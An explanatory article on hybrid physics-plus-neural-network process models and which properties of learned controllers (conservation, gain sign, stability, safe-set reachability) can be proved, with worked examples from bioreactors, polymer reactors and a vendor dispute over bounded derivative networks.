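# Can models that combine physics with neural networks help verify learned controllers?

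## What is a hybrid model, and what would count as verifying it?

A hybrid model, also commonly called a grey-box model, describes a physical system by combining equations from known science or engineering with a component fitted to data, now usually a neural network. Chemical engineers began building these models in the early 1990s for reactors where they could write equations for the material balances but not for the reaction rates. Engineers now also use them for vehicles, batteries and biological processes, to predict what a system will do and to design its controller.

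Neural networks on their own are hard to verify. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists familiar problems with learned robot controllers: nobody can tell from the weights how they will behave, they do poorly in conditions unlike the training data, and small malicious changes to the input can disrupt them. But engineers have long had methods for proving how systems with known equations behave. Combining a network with such equations might leave them less to prove.

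In control engineering, the plant is the physical system being controlled, such as a reactor, a building or a drone. Its state is the list of numbers that describe its condition at one moment, such as temperatures and concentrations, or positions and speeds. The controller takes measurements and issues commands, such as to open a valve or raise the thrust. The plant and controller, each acting on the other, form the closed loop. Safety and stability are properties of the closed loop, so a proof about the controller alone does little to establish them. For example, a controller that steadies one drone may crash a heavier one.

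A white-box model consists only of known equations, and its parameters are physical quantities, such as a mass or a friction coefficient. A black-box model is learned entirely from data, and its individual weights have no physical meaning. A hybrid, or grey-box, model combines known equations with a learned part. *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements* (2026) describes all three for one vehicle. The white-box version uses a standard formula for tyre forces and a drivetrain model, with 16 unknown physical parameters. The black-box version replaces these with a small neural network, and the grey-box version adds the two together.

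Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch (2024) report in *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies* that process engineers say "hybrid" while control engineers say "grey-box", a broader term that also covers physical equations supplemented with empirical formulas. The difference matters little for questions of proof. In control theory, "hybrid system" has a separate meaning, a system that mixes continuous motion with discrete switching.

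Schweidtmann and colleagues trace the field to Dimitris Psichogios and Lyle Ungar, whose 1992 bioreactor model put a neural network inside known balance equations. Psichogios and Ungar reported better prediction outside the tested range, less need for data, and a model that people can interpret, which are still the usual arguments for hybrids. Schweidtmann and colleagues use a small example to show why a hybrid needs less data. Suppose a response depends on three factors. Testing every combination of high and low values takes 2³ = 8 experiments. If engineers already know that the third factor enters as x₃/(x₃ + p), the network has to learn only the effect of the other two, which takes four experiments. The model can also predict at untested values of x₃, as long as the known formula holds.

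Machine learning researchers developed a second line of work, called physics-informed machine learning, which imposes differential equations on neural networks. *Perspectives on the integration between first-principles and data-driven modeling* (Bradley, Kim and colleagues, 2022) notes that the mathematics dates from the 1990s and that faster computers and automatic differentiation later made it practical. Many of the designs are the same as those in process engineering, and they are likewise described by the network's layout and the quantity that training minimises. *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Samadi and Schuppert, 2026) argues that such descriptions are a poor basis for verification because they do not separate what the model must satisfy from what it has only learned from data.

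### Where the network sits

In a serial hybrid, a network estimates an unknown quantity in the known equations. For example, a reaction may use up a substance of concentration c while its catalyst slowly loses strength. Chemistry gives the form of the equation, dc/dt = −k·c, but the rate k changes with temperature, concentration and time in ways that are hard to derive. The network estimates k, and the equation uses that estimate to compute how fast c changes. Bradley and colleagues call this arrangement mechanism estimation. The equation limits the network's effect, because a concentration that starts positive stays positive for any finite values of k, since the rate of change shrinks along with c. But the equation still allows some impossible results, such as the reactant's concentration increasing when k is negative.

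A residual network corrects the mechanistic part by adding to its output. Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich (2025), in *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning*, write the rate of change of the state as

dx/dt = f_phys(x) + f_unk(x),

where f_phys is the known physics, f_unk stands for effects such as friction, wear and heating, and a network approximates f_unk. (Their full version also has external inputs.) The mechanistic part can make predictions by itself here, and the network only improves them. That is convenient, but it gives up some of the protection of the serial form. An arbitrary correction added to a law-abiding prediction can break the law, and Spotorno and colleagues point out that residual hybrids do not by themselves enforce conserved quantities or other exact relations. Schweidtmann and colleagues add that the correction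 is generally trustworthy only within the range of the training data.

The two designs are less distinct than their names suggest. When a model runs forward in time, each prediction becomes the input to the next, so the outputs of the mechanistic and learned parts affect each other's later inputs.

A constrained architecture shapes the network so that its output obeys a law whatever the weights. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, describe one for systems that store, exchange and lose energy. Its equation is

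dx/dt = (J − R)·∇H(x) + G·u,

where H is the stored energy, ∇H its slope, J a matrix that moves energy around inside the system, R a matrix that drains it, and G·u the effect of outside commands. Networks produce two unrestricted matrices S and L, and the model then sets J = S − Sᵀ and R = L·Lᵀ. For any S at all, this J neither creates nor destroys energy. For any L at all, this R can only remove it. The model therefore cannot gain more energy than the commands put in, however badly the training went. Another route is projection: the network makes a free prediction, and a final step moves it to the nearest point that satisfies the law.

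The last possibility is to put the network in the controller. A residual policy adds a learned command to the command of a hand-designed controller, and the plant receives the sum.

### Building a law in, or penalising violations

The most common form of physics-informed learning does none of this. Instead, training minimises the usual prediction error plus a penalty proportional to how far the network's output violates the known equations. Bradley and colleagues call this a soft constraint because the trained network is not guaranteed to satisfy the equations. It may satisfy them well on average in training and still drift from them over a long prediction, as small errors compound.

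Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, measured the difference on two small artificial tasks in which an exact equation ties the outputs to the inputs. They trained the same network three times: plain, with a penalty, and with a projection step. The results on held-out data were:

| Version | Squared error, task 1 | Average violation, task 1 | Squared error, task 2 | Average violation, task 2 |
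|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 123.5 | 9.13 | 12.5 | 2.51 |
| Penalty in training | 606.6 | 0.124 | 100.4 | 2.55 |
| Law built in | 75.9 | 0.000000035 | 7.9 | 0.00000042 |

On the first task, the penalty cut the violation by a factor of about 70 but made the predictions much worse. On the second, it made the predictions worse without reducing the violation. Both runs used a single penalty weight of 100. Careful tuning might give better results, but a small average violation would still not be a proof.

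Some methods enforce the physical law exactly during training, then drop the enforcing step to save computation. They belong with the penalty methods, because the network in use was only trained to satisfy the law and nothing enforces it any longer. The underlying principle, as Samadi and Schuppert put it, is that a physical law holds regardless of data, so its enforcement should not depend on how much data was available.

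The review *Physics-informed machine learning for combustion* (2025) recommends building laws in by default, and using penalties where the requirement is not strict, where the law is difficult or cumbersome to build in, or where building it in interferes with training. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), which deals with models that predict the effects of an agent's actions, warns that a wrong hard constraint biases a model in ways a penalty would not. A third task from Iftakher and colleagues illustrates this. The network had to learn y = x² for x between 1 and 2, under the built-in rule that y may not exceed x. This rule is wrong for every x above 1, where x² is greater than x. At x = 2 the correct value is 4, but the network satisfies the rule and so can output at most 2.

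### What a guarantee can be about

Formal verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. The goal is to prove that every possible behaviour satisfies the specification, or to find a counterexample. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish verification from falsification, which only searches for failures, because finding none does not prove that the system meets the specification.

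Four kinds of specification matter most for hybrid models and their controllers:

- Conservation: mass, energy or some other quantity adds up as it should.
- Direction of response: the gain, meaning how much and in which direction an output changes when an input changes, has the right sign. More heating must not predict a colder room.
- Stability: after a disturbance the system settles at or near its target.
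- Staying in a safe set: the state never leaves a region that the designers have declared acceptable.

One does not imply another. For example, the energy-based model above obeys its energy law for every setting of the weights, but Drgoňa and colleagues note that it may not settle where the plant does. If the plant rests at the origin, the slope of the stored energy must be zero there, and the architecture does not enforce this for the learned energy.

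### A plant in one line

A plant with a single state is enough to show how the proofs work:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + d(x(k)).

Here x(k) is the distance from the target at time step k, u(k) is the command, and d is whatever the known equation leaves out, say a force that depends on position in some unknown way. Without a command, and with d at zero, the error grows by 20% at every step. A hand-designed controller, u = −0.7x, changes that. The closed loop becomes

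x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + d(x(k)).

Now suppose that |d| never exceeds some number δ. Then |x(k+1)| ≤ 0.5|x(k)| + δ, and applying this k times from the start gives

|x(k)| ≤ 0.5ᵏ|x(0)| + δ(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) ≤ 0.5ᵏ|x(0)| + 2δ.

The first term shrinks to zero, so |x| eventually stays below 2δ plus any positive margin, however small. No smaller bound is possible without knowing more about d, because if d equals δ everywhere, a plant that starts at x = 2δ stays there.

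This example uses three standard tools of proof. One is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and whose steady decrease proves that a system settles. Here |x| works as that function because it decreases at every step where it is greater than 2δ. Once |x| is at or below 2δ, it may rise again, but never above 2δ.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. Without d, the closed loop has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, so the distance between any two trajectories halves with each step. A Lipschitz constant for d would limit how much this unknown term can vary between measured points.

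The reachable set contains all states the system can get to from given starting states. Suppose x starts anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, δ is 0.1, and anything beyond ±0.5 is unsafe. After one step x lies within ±0.3, after two within ±0.25, and the interval keeps shrinking towards ±0.2. Since it never touches the unsafe region, the system is proved safe from those starting states. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition that the reachable set and the unsafe set must not overlap at any time step. For most real systems nobody can compute the reachable set exactly, so software computes a larger set that encloses it. The excess size can cause a false alarm, but it cannot make the check miss a danger that the model contains. The excess tends to accumulate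 over many steps, sometimes until the result is useless.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose an engineer does not know d and models it with a network n(x), whose last layer limits its output to between −0.1 and 0.1. The hybrid model is x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + n(x(k)), and the controller is still u = −0.7x. "Verified" could now mean three different things.

The first is that the model obeys a law. In this model, raising the command u by one unit always raises the next state by exactly one unit, because u is not an input to the network. The second is that the controller is safe for the model. The interval calculation above proves this for all starting points within ±0.4. The third is that the controller is safe for the plant, which can be false even when both proofs about the model are correct. If the real d is 0.3 everywhere, for example, a plant that starts at 0.4 moves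 to 0.5 and then to 0.55, which is outside the safe set.

Much of the literature proves the first or the second claim, but users of a machine need the third. Model predictive control is a typical case. It uses a model to plan ahead, applies the first command of the plan, and then plans again. According to Drgoňa and colleagues, its basic guarantee of stability and safety requires the model to capture the real dynamics perfectly. More cautious versions drop that condition, usually assuming limits on the disturbances instead, but they perform less well.

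The first two claims in the example are guarantees by construction, which hold for every setting of the network's weights. Proving them therefore doesn't require inspecting the weights, and the proof still holds after retraining. The third can only be a conditional guarantee, which depends on an assumption about the learned part or about what it leaves out. This assumption is usually an error bound, a limit on how much the model and plant can differ over a stated set of conditions. For the safe set here, it would be enough to prove that |d| ≤ 0.25 for all x within ±0.5, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.5, which is still within the set.

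Learning can reduce δ. If the controller also subtracts the network's estimate of the unknown force, so that u = −0.7x − n(x), the closed loop becomes x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + d(x(k)) − n(x(k)). Then δ has to cover only the network's error instead of the whole unknown force. A good network therefore gives a tighter guarantee, provided that someone can establish a bound on its error.

A verification foothold is a part of the system about which something useful can be proved without understanding the whole network. Two examples are the limit on the output of n and the fact that n does not depend on u. Neither gives an engineer any information about the size of the real d.

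Ordinary training does not supply δ. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) notes that modellers fit their models to minimise average error, which does not bound the largest deviation. It adds that a property proved on the model carries over to the plant only if the proof accounts for every deviation. Engineers can estimate δ from physical limits or from measured runs of the plant. However, a finite number of samples can show only that the model and plant agree on those samples, not that they agree in general (*Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, 2024).

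## What do mass and energy balances guarantee whatever the network learns?

A fed-batch bioreactor is a tank in which cells grow on sugar while a pump adds fresh sugar solution, and which the operators empty only at the end of the run. Psichogios and Ungar (1992), in *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*, built their hybrid for a reactor of this kind. The mass balances for its cells, sugar and liquid are

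dX/dt = μX − (F/V)·X

dS/dt = −μX/Y + (F/V)·(S_in − S)

dV/dt = F.

X is the concentration of cells, S the concentration of sugar, V the volume of liquid, F the pump rate and S_in the sugar concentration in the feed. The yield Y is the mass of new cells per gram of sugar consumed. The terms with F/V account for feeding and dilution. All of this is bookkeeping except μ, the specific growth rate, which is how fast each gram of cells produces more cells. It depends on biology and may not simply rise with sugar concentration. *Solving differential equations with unknown constitutive relations as recurrent neural networks* (2017) uses a similar reactor as a test case and generates its data with the Haldane formula, in which growth speeds up with more sugar and then slows as excess sugar inhibits the cells. In the serial hybrid, the network supplies μ.

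### Learning a rate that nobody measured

Ordinary training needs examples of the correct output, but no instrument measures μ. Training can instead pass the network's estimate through the balance equation and compare the result with something that instruments do measure. Suppose a run without feeding starts with 1 g/l of cells and the network estimates a constant μ of 0.2 per hour. The equation dX/dt = μX then gives X = e^(μt), which predicts e^0.4 ≈ 1.49 g/l after two hours. If the measured value is 1.82, the prediction is 0.33 too low. A small increase in μ raises the prediction by t·X ≈ 2.98 times as much, so μ should go up by about 0.33/2.98 ≈ 0.11 (the exact increase is 0.10). The training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the estimate, then repeats the process.

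Lauret, Boyer and Gatina (2012), in *Hybrid modelling of a sugar boiling process*, did this for a 60 m³ crystallizer in a working sugar mill. Their network estimates how fast the crystals grow, and a mass balance converts the growth rate into the total mass of crystals. A second differential equation, solved alongside the mass balance, gives the sensitivity of that mass to the growth rate. In the example above, this sensitivity was t·X.

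Psichogios and Ungar compared the hybrid with a pure neural network and with two standard ways of estimating an unknown parameter: the extended Kalman filter, which revises its estimate with each new measurement, and direct fitting by numerical optimisation. The hybrid was more accurate than the pure network and needed fewer training examples. It also gave better estimates than either standard method when there was no formula for the unknown parameter. It can predict future runs as well, because the network has learned how the parameter depends on conditions. However, if instruments measure only some of the states, engineers need a further method to reconstruct the rest.

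### A total that no network can change

With the pump off, the balances reduce to dX/dt = μX and dS/dt = −μX/Y. Multiplying the second by Y and adding it to the first gives

d(X + Y·S)/dt = μX − μX = 0.

The growth rate μ cancels in the balance for X + Y·S, so this total stays constant for any μ, including one from an untrained network. If a batch starts with X = 1 and S = 10, and Y is 0.5, the total stays at 6. The model therefore guarantees by construction that biomass X cannot exceed 6 as long as S is not negative.

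With the pump running, the total amount V·(X + Y·S) grows at the rate Y·S_in·F, which depends only on the feed. The mass of cells in the tank therefore can't exceed the starting total plus Y times the sugar added, again as long as S stays non-negative. This bound holds for any feeding policy and any growth rate. If a learned controller operates the pump, a hard limit on the total sugar it may add also limits the mass of cells in the model.

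An energy balance gives a similar bound on temperature. Suppose converting 1 mol/l of reactant warms the tank by 30 K. If c is the reactant's concentration, T the temperature, r the learned reaction rate and q the rate at which cooling lowers the temperature, then dc/dt = −r and dT/dt = 30r − q. The sum T + 30c changes at the rate −q, so it never rises, because cooling only removes heat. A tank that starts at 300 K with 2 mol/l of reactant therefore can't exceed 360 K while c is non-negative, however fast the reaction runs and whatever the controller does with the cooling valve. This proves the tank safe if its limit is 380 K, but not if its limit is 340 K, because safety then depends on whether cooling keeps up with the reaction. The bound also assumes a constant heat capacity and no second reaction that releases heat.

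In general, a closed tank follows dx/dt = N·r, where x lists the concentrations, r lists the reaction rates, and each column of N gives the amounts that one reaction produces or consumes. Any set of weights w with wᵀN = 0 gives a total wᵀx that no choice of r can change. The number of independent totals is the number of substances minus the number of independent reactions. The example has two substances and one reaction, so it has one independent total.

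Some serial hybrids have no such conserved total. *Model Transferability and Reduced Experimental Burden in Cell Culture Process Development* (Bayer, Duerkop and colleagues, 2021) models hamster cells that produce an antibody. Its equations track two quantities, cells and antibody, and the network supplies a separate rate for each. Because neither rate constrains the other, nothing is conserved, and the equations alone would allow cells to produce any amount of antibody from any amount of sugar. An engineer who wants a conservation guarantee therefore has to check N.

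### What the balance leaves open

The biomass limit of 6 depends on S staying non-negative, which the balances do not ensure. Suppose the network outputs μ = 0.3 per hour regardless of the sugar level. Then X = e^(0.3t), which reaches 6 after about six hours, when the sugar runs out. After eight hours the model predicts X ≈ 11 and S ≈ −10, which still satisfies the balance X + 0.5·S = 6.

Trained networks can also produce negative concentrations. In *A Simultaneous Approach for Training Neural Differential-Algebraic Systems of Equations* (2025), a hybrid model of a simulated fed-batch reactor fitted its two training runs well but predicted a negative sugar concentration from one of two new starting points. The paper notes that no training method rules this out when an ordinary solver runs the model. It instead computes the whole run as an optimisation problem that forbids negative concentrations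 and changes the network's output as little as possible. In that case, the prediction also became more accurate.

A simpler fix is to set μ = S·n(X, S), where n is the network. Growth then stops when the sugar runs out, whatever the network's weights. Sugar that starts positive stays positive, so the limit of 6 holds unconditionally within the model. As in the earlier catalyst example, the direction of the reaction still needs its own constraint, because n could be negative.

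The proof applies to the exact solution of the equations, but a computer approximates that solution in finite steps. Suppose X = 5, S = 2 and n = 0.3, and the solver takes a half-hour step with the rates held fixed. Sugar falls by 0.5 × (0.3 × 2) × 5/0.5 = 3, to −1, and biomass rises to 6.5. The total is still 6, because this method and the other common ones in its family preserve such sums at any step size. But they can make sugar negative, so anyone who relies on it staying non-negative also has to check the step size or the solver.

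The balance does not constrain the speed of the reaction either. A network that outputs a rate a hundred times too high satisfies the same balance and reaches the same final biomass, only sooner. Designers can bound the speed in the model by capping the output of n, but this does not guarantee that real cells stay below the cap.

### When the yield is wrong

The balance on X + Y·S covers only part of the mass. With a yield of 0.5, 10 g of sugar becomes 5 g of cells, and the rest leaves as carbon dioxide and other products that the equations do not track. The balance also relies on a constant yield, which is an empirical assumption rather than a law of nature like conservation of atoms. *Latent State Space Extension for Interpretable Hybrid Mechanistic Models* (2023) warns that real cultures often violate assumptions of this kind. The paper fitted a simple growth model to simulated *E. coli*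 data and let its parameters drift over time. The parameters stayed nearly constant when the bacteria produced little acetate, a by-product missing from the simple model, but the fitted yield on sugar fell when acetate built up to about 0.4 g/l.

Suppose the model uses Y = 0.5 but the real yield is 0.6. The real culture can then reach 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7 g/l of cells, above the maximum of 6 g/l proved for the model, because the model's invariant doesn't hold for the real culture. No choice of growth rate μ can fix this, since the model always has 4 g/l of sugar left when it has 4 g/l of cells, while the real culture has 5 g/l left. A network trained on both measurements can only distort μ to spread the error between them.

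The mistake is easy to detect, though, because the model keeps X + 0.5·S constant. In the real culture, this total has risen from 6 to 6.5 by that point, and an engineer can see this from two measurements without examining the network. The cause might be a wrong yield, a faulty sensor or an unmodelled reaction.

Another option is to assume less. If the yield can vary between 0.4 and 0.6 and the reaction only runs forwards, biomass cannot exceed 7. This limit is looser, but it holds for more plants. The guarantee depends on the direction of the reaction and on the yield, which people can measure, but not on the network's accuracy.

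### How well do these models extrapolate?

A conservation law guarantees little about accuracy. In the batch example, the model stays on the line X + 0.5·S = 6 whatever the growth rate, but the network determines where on that line it is at any given time. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether hybrids predict well in new conditions.

*Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics* (Almanasreh, Mitsos and Cramer, 2026) models a batch reaction that links small molecules (monomer) into long chains. The balance is dM/dt = −k(T)·M·R, where M is the monomer concentration, k(T) is a rate constant with a known dependence on temperature, and R is the concentration of reactive chain ends, which the network estimates. The factor M plays the same role as S in the remedy above, so conversion can never exceed 100%. The only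 measure the paper describes to keep conversion from falling is a penalty in training.

Three models were trained on two noisy runs of 25 points each, at 55 or 60 °C, and tested on a new recipe at 70 °C. The typical (root-mean-square) error in conversion, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.013 for the hybrid, 0.31 for a network that learned the whole rate of change, and 0.68 for a network that predicted the next value directly.

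That is a large gap, but the test favoured the hybrid. All the data came from a simulator, and the hybrid used the simulator's own temperature law. The pure networks had to learn the effect of temperature from data at no more than two temperatures, five degrees apart. The mass balance alone probably contributed little to the accuracy, since a suitable R can produce any steadily rising conversion curve. Almanasreh and colleagues credit the hybrid's success at 70 °C partly to the temperature dependence it retains, and they list mismatch between model and plant among the difficulties they did not test.

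Studies with real data show smaller but still useful gains. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) describes a hybrid model of antibody production developed with 81 runs. When the modellers trained it on runs with low product concentrations and tested it on runs with high ones, its error grew by 5–10%, while the error of partial least squares, a standard linear regression method, grew by 50–80%. This comparison does not show how a pure neural network would have done.

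Lauret and colleagues trained their hybrid model on one batch from the sugar mill and tested it on three others. The usual growth formula needed different parameters for each batch, with an exponent of 1.5 for the first and 2.2 for the second. The hybrid predicted all three test batches with one set of weights and did better than the formula fitted to the first batch, although its predictions were noticeably off at the start of one test batch.

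Bayer and colleagues trained their model on 18 cultures in 300 ml flasks and tested it in a 15-litre tank. The change was demanding because the same settings gave a peak of 20.8 million cells per millilitre in the flasks but only 10.5 million in the tank. The errors were about 11% for cell count and 18% for product. But the network's inputs included sugar and amino acid levels measured in the tank during the run, so the model could not have predicted a run before it began. The study also used software from a company listed among the authors' affiliations.

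A hybrid can also transfer badly. *Machine learning-based hybrid dynamic modeling and economic predictive control of carbon capture* (2025) simulated a plant that removes carbon dioxide from a ship's exhaust. Its mechanistic part consisted of mass and energy balances with some wrong coefficients, and a residual network corrected the predictions of all 103 states. The training data covered engine loads of 40–70% only. For comparison, a pure network received four times as much data, so that the two models performed similarly within that range. The mean squared errors were:

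| Engine load | Hybrid | Pure network |
|---|---|---|
| 40–70% (as in training) | 0.0040 | 0.0068 |
| 80–100% | 0.0101 | 0.0313 |
| 10–30% | 0.1852 | 0.8784 |

The hybrid was better in all three ranges, but its error at low load was 46 times as large as in the training range. When the same design was trained on more data, covering all three ranges, its error at low load was only 0.0004. The design could therefore represent low-load operation, but the equations could not make up for the missing data.

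This fits the earlier warning that a residual network's correction is trustworthy only within the range of its training data. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* that a serial hybrid whose equations have the wrong structure should not be expected to beat a purely mechanistic model. In *Modeling chemical processes using prior knowledge and neural networks*, a study of penicillin production, Thompson and Kramer proposed a partial safeguard in which a simple process model governs the predictions wherever training data are lacking. Those predictions are only as good as the simple model, but engineers at least know what it will do.

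### Where industry uses them

Hybrid models are well established in research on process control, but much less so in working control systems. Lawrence and colleagues found that machine learning has spread furthest in soft sensors, which estimate hard-to-measure quantities, such as product quality, from easy measurements, such as temperature and flow. Even there, only 13 of the 534 publications they counted on data-driven methods reported industrial use, though they note that companies may not publish all their work. Researchers have studied hybrid soft sensors less than purely mechanistic or purely data-driven ones.

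Lawrence and colleagues report that mechanistic models underlie most successful installations of model predictive control and of real-time optimisation, which keeps adjusting a plant's targets to improve its economics. They describe a "dearth of industrial or experimental implementations" of hybrid models in these roles.

Hybrids have spread most in biotechnology, because data there are scarce and expensive. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) finds that they are increasingly used in the stage of production where cells are grown. According to *Hybrid deep modeling of a CHO-K1 fed-batch process*, most hybrids for hamster cells, the industry's standard hosts, are small, combining balances for 2 to 12 substances with a network that has a single hidden layer. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek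 and colleagues, 2023) lists estimating hard-to-measure parameters and states as a main use. It names safety requirements and lack of data as major obstacles to machine learning in these plants, where collecting new data often means stopping production.

*A Hybrid Science-Guided Machine Learning Approach for Modeling Chemical Processes* (Sharma and Liu, 2021) surveys a wider range of uses, including monitoring, scale-up and predictive maintenance. In one example, researchers combined mass balances with networks for the reaction rates and the viscosity to optimise production in an industrial penicillin process. Sharma and Liu recommend hybrids for developing new processes, where extrapolation matters, and consider a pure machine learning model adequate for a plant that runs steadily.

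Engineers accept such models based on tests rather than proofs. Lawrence and colleagues describe a procedure for soft sensors in which a team checks the estimates against held-out data, then runs the sensor live and compares it with laboratory samples, which may arrive only every 8 or 24 hours. If the results stay reasonable, the sensor becomes a measuring device in a control loop, where its errors affect the commands that the plant receives.

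## How can a model be made to predict the right direction of response?

A mass balance limits how much a reactor can produce, but it does not determine the sign of the gain, which a controller needs to turn a valve in the right direction. If a tank is too cold and the model has the wrong sign for the steam valve, the controller closes the valve to warm the tank. The tank gets colder, so the controller closes the valve further.

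### Why the sign matters more than the forecast

Suppose a plant settles at y = g·u + h, where u is the command, g the gain and h the effect of everything else. The controller measures the error e, which is the target minus y, and changes the command by s·e/m. Here m is the model's estimate of the gain, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how boldly the controller moves. The error after the correction is

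e_new = e − g·(s·e/m) = (1 − s·g/m)·e.

The term h has dropped out, so the controller can reach the target even if the model's estimate of h is far off. Each correction starts from a measurement, which already includes the effect of h. Commercial predictive controllers work in a similar way. In their survey of vendors, Qin and Badgwell (2003) report that these controllers typically shift their forecasts by a constant to match the latest measurement.

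An error in the size of the gain is more serious, but caution can make up for it. Let the real gain g be 1. If m is 2, a full correction (s = 1) halves the error each time. If m is 0.25, full corrections turn an error of 1 into −3 and then 9. With s = 0.25, however, the same model brings the plant to its target in one move. A wrong sign has no such remedy. If m is −1, the error grows by a factor of 1 + s at every step, so caution only slows the growth. An estimate close to zero is also dangerous, because the controller divides by it. (The calculation ignores how long the plant takes to respond, so even a correct sign does not replace a stability proof.)

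A model can forecast accurately and still predict the wrong direction of response. Suppose the real plant follows y = u, and a trained model has the form y = u + 0.1·sin(20u). The model's forecasts are never off by more than 0.1, so it would pass most tests of forecast accuracy. But its slope is 1 + 2·cos(20u), which ranges from −1 to 3 and is negative over a third of the operating range. There, a controller that relied on the slope would move the wrong way. Control engineers call this gain inversion.

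### A dispute between two software companies

Gain inversion became a commercial problem around 2000 in plants that make plastics. One reactor produces many grades of plastic, and its gains differ from grade to grade. In *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control*, Piche, Keeler and colleagues describe a Chevron polyethylene reactor in Texas where some gains vary by a factor of ten or more. Operators there change the grade every few days, and the plastic made during each change is substandard. A linear model has constant gains, so it suits only a small part of such a plant's operating range.

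Piche and his co-authors worked for Pavilion Technologies, which sold a controller that combined two models. Operators can rarely run experiments across a plant's whole range, but they keep years of records. A neural network learns from these records where the plant settles for each combination of inputs. A small linear model, usually fitted to tests in one operating region, describes how the plant gets there. When operators ask for a new grade, the software calculates the final settings, takes the network's slope, or gain, at the start and end of the change, and interpolates between the two. If the gain is 4 at the start and 0.4 at the end, the controller uses 2.2 halfway.

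The software also lets engineers set limits on the two end gains. If the limits keep both end gains positive, every gain between them is positive too, so the sign is fixed for the whole change. The limits override the network, which may still have the wrong slope. Pavilion had also added a way to limit the network's own gains, using a method developed in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Gain Constraints* (Hartman, 2000).

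The main critics, Turner and Guiver, worked for a competitor, AspenTech. Their paper, *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network*, gives ten reasons why neural networks should never control a manufacturing plant. Some are rhetorical, but two concern the gain directly. First, standard networks have regions of zero gain. Their units usually apply a function such as tanh, whose curve flattens out on both sides, so the output hardly responds to the input far from the training data. Second, the gain can be inverted, which makes valves close when they should open. Turner and Guiver object that Hartman's method checks the gains at only a tiny sample of possible inputs, so it can't guarantee the gains at the inputs in between.

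Qin and Badgwell agree about the flat regions and call the problem well known, although Badgwell also worked at AspenTech. They note that AspenTech's own earlier controller, Aspen Target, contained a neural network. The controller calculated a confidence index and gradually switched the network off where the index was low, leaving only a linear model. Turner and Guiver ridicule such workarounds, but their example is a patent associated with Pavilion rather than Aspen Target.

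### How the bounded derivative network limits the gain

Turner and Guiver proposed an alternative, the bounded derivative network. They use an ordinary tanh network as the formula for the slope, then integrate it to get the model. The integral of tanh x is log(cosh x), where cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2. Their example with one input is

y = log(cosh x) + 1.1x,

which has the slope

dy/dx = tanh x + 1.1.

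Since tanh x lies between −1 and 1, the slope always lies between 0.1 and 2.1. It is about 0.1 at x = −5, 1.1 at x = 0 and about 2.1 at x = 5. Outside that range the curve is almost straight, so the model extrapolates along a sloped line. To raise y by one unit, a controller never has to move x by more than 1/0.1 = 10 units.

The number 1.1 is essential here. With 0.9x in its place, the slope would lie between −0.1 and 1.9, and the gain would invert for every x below about −1.47. The guarantee therefore depends on the weights, and training has to keep them within limits. In slightly simplified notation, a network with several inputs is

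y = c + Σₖ vₖxₖ + Σⱼ aⱼ·log cosh(Σₖ wⱼₖxₖ + bⱼ),

and its slope with respect to the input xₖ is

∂y/∂xₖ = vₖ + Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ·tanh(…).

Each tanh lies between −1 and 1, so this slope lies between vₖ − Σⱼ|aⱼwⱼₖ| and vₖ + Σⱼ|aⱼwⱼₖ|. If training keeps the lower limit positive, the gain has the right sign for every possible input. Checking this takes one sum over the weights and no test data. Designers can also build the guarantee into the model by computing vₖ as Σⱼ|aⱼwⱼₖ| plus a number that is always positive.

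Turner and Guiver acknowledge that the calculated limits may be wider than the real range of slopes. For example, when two units cancel each other, as in log(cosh x) − log(cosh x), the slope is zero everywhere, but the formula gives limits of −2 and 2. Training may therefore reject some networks whose gains are fine.

A harder problem arises when a controller adjusts several inputs at once. Suppose two valves affect two outputs and all four gains equal 1. Each gain is within the limits of 0.1 and 2.1, but no combination of valve positions can raise one output without raising the other. A controller that inverts these gains would again divide by zero. Turner and Guiver criticize ordinary networks for this problem and claim that their own network is always invertible, but limits on the separate gains do not ensure that.

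The method also assumes that the real gain keeps one sign. Cell growth under the Haldane formula breaks this assumption, because too much sugar slows growth. A controller using a model whose gain is always positive would keep adding sugar to a culture that already had too much. Engineers have to know the sign from the science of the plant and know that it holds over the whole operating range.

### Who used these controllers?

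Most of the evidence comes from the companies that sold these controllers. Piche and colleagues report that Pavilion's controller halved both the variance of the main quality measure at the Chevron plant and the average time of a grade change. They also count 50 other applications in refining, chemicals, food and paper. Qin and Badgwell collected figures from vendors in mid-1999, before the bounded derivative network reached the market. The vendors reported 93 nonlinear predictive controllers, compared with more than 4,500 linear ones. Pavilion had installed 15 of the 21 nonlinear controllers in polymer plants, and AspenTech had installed one.

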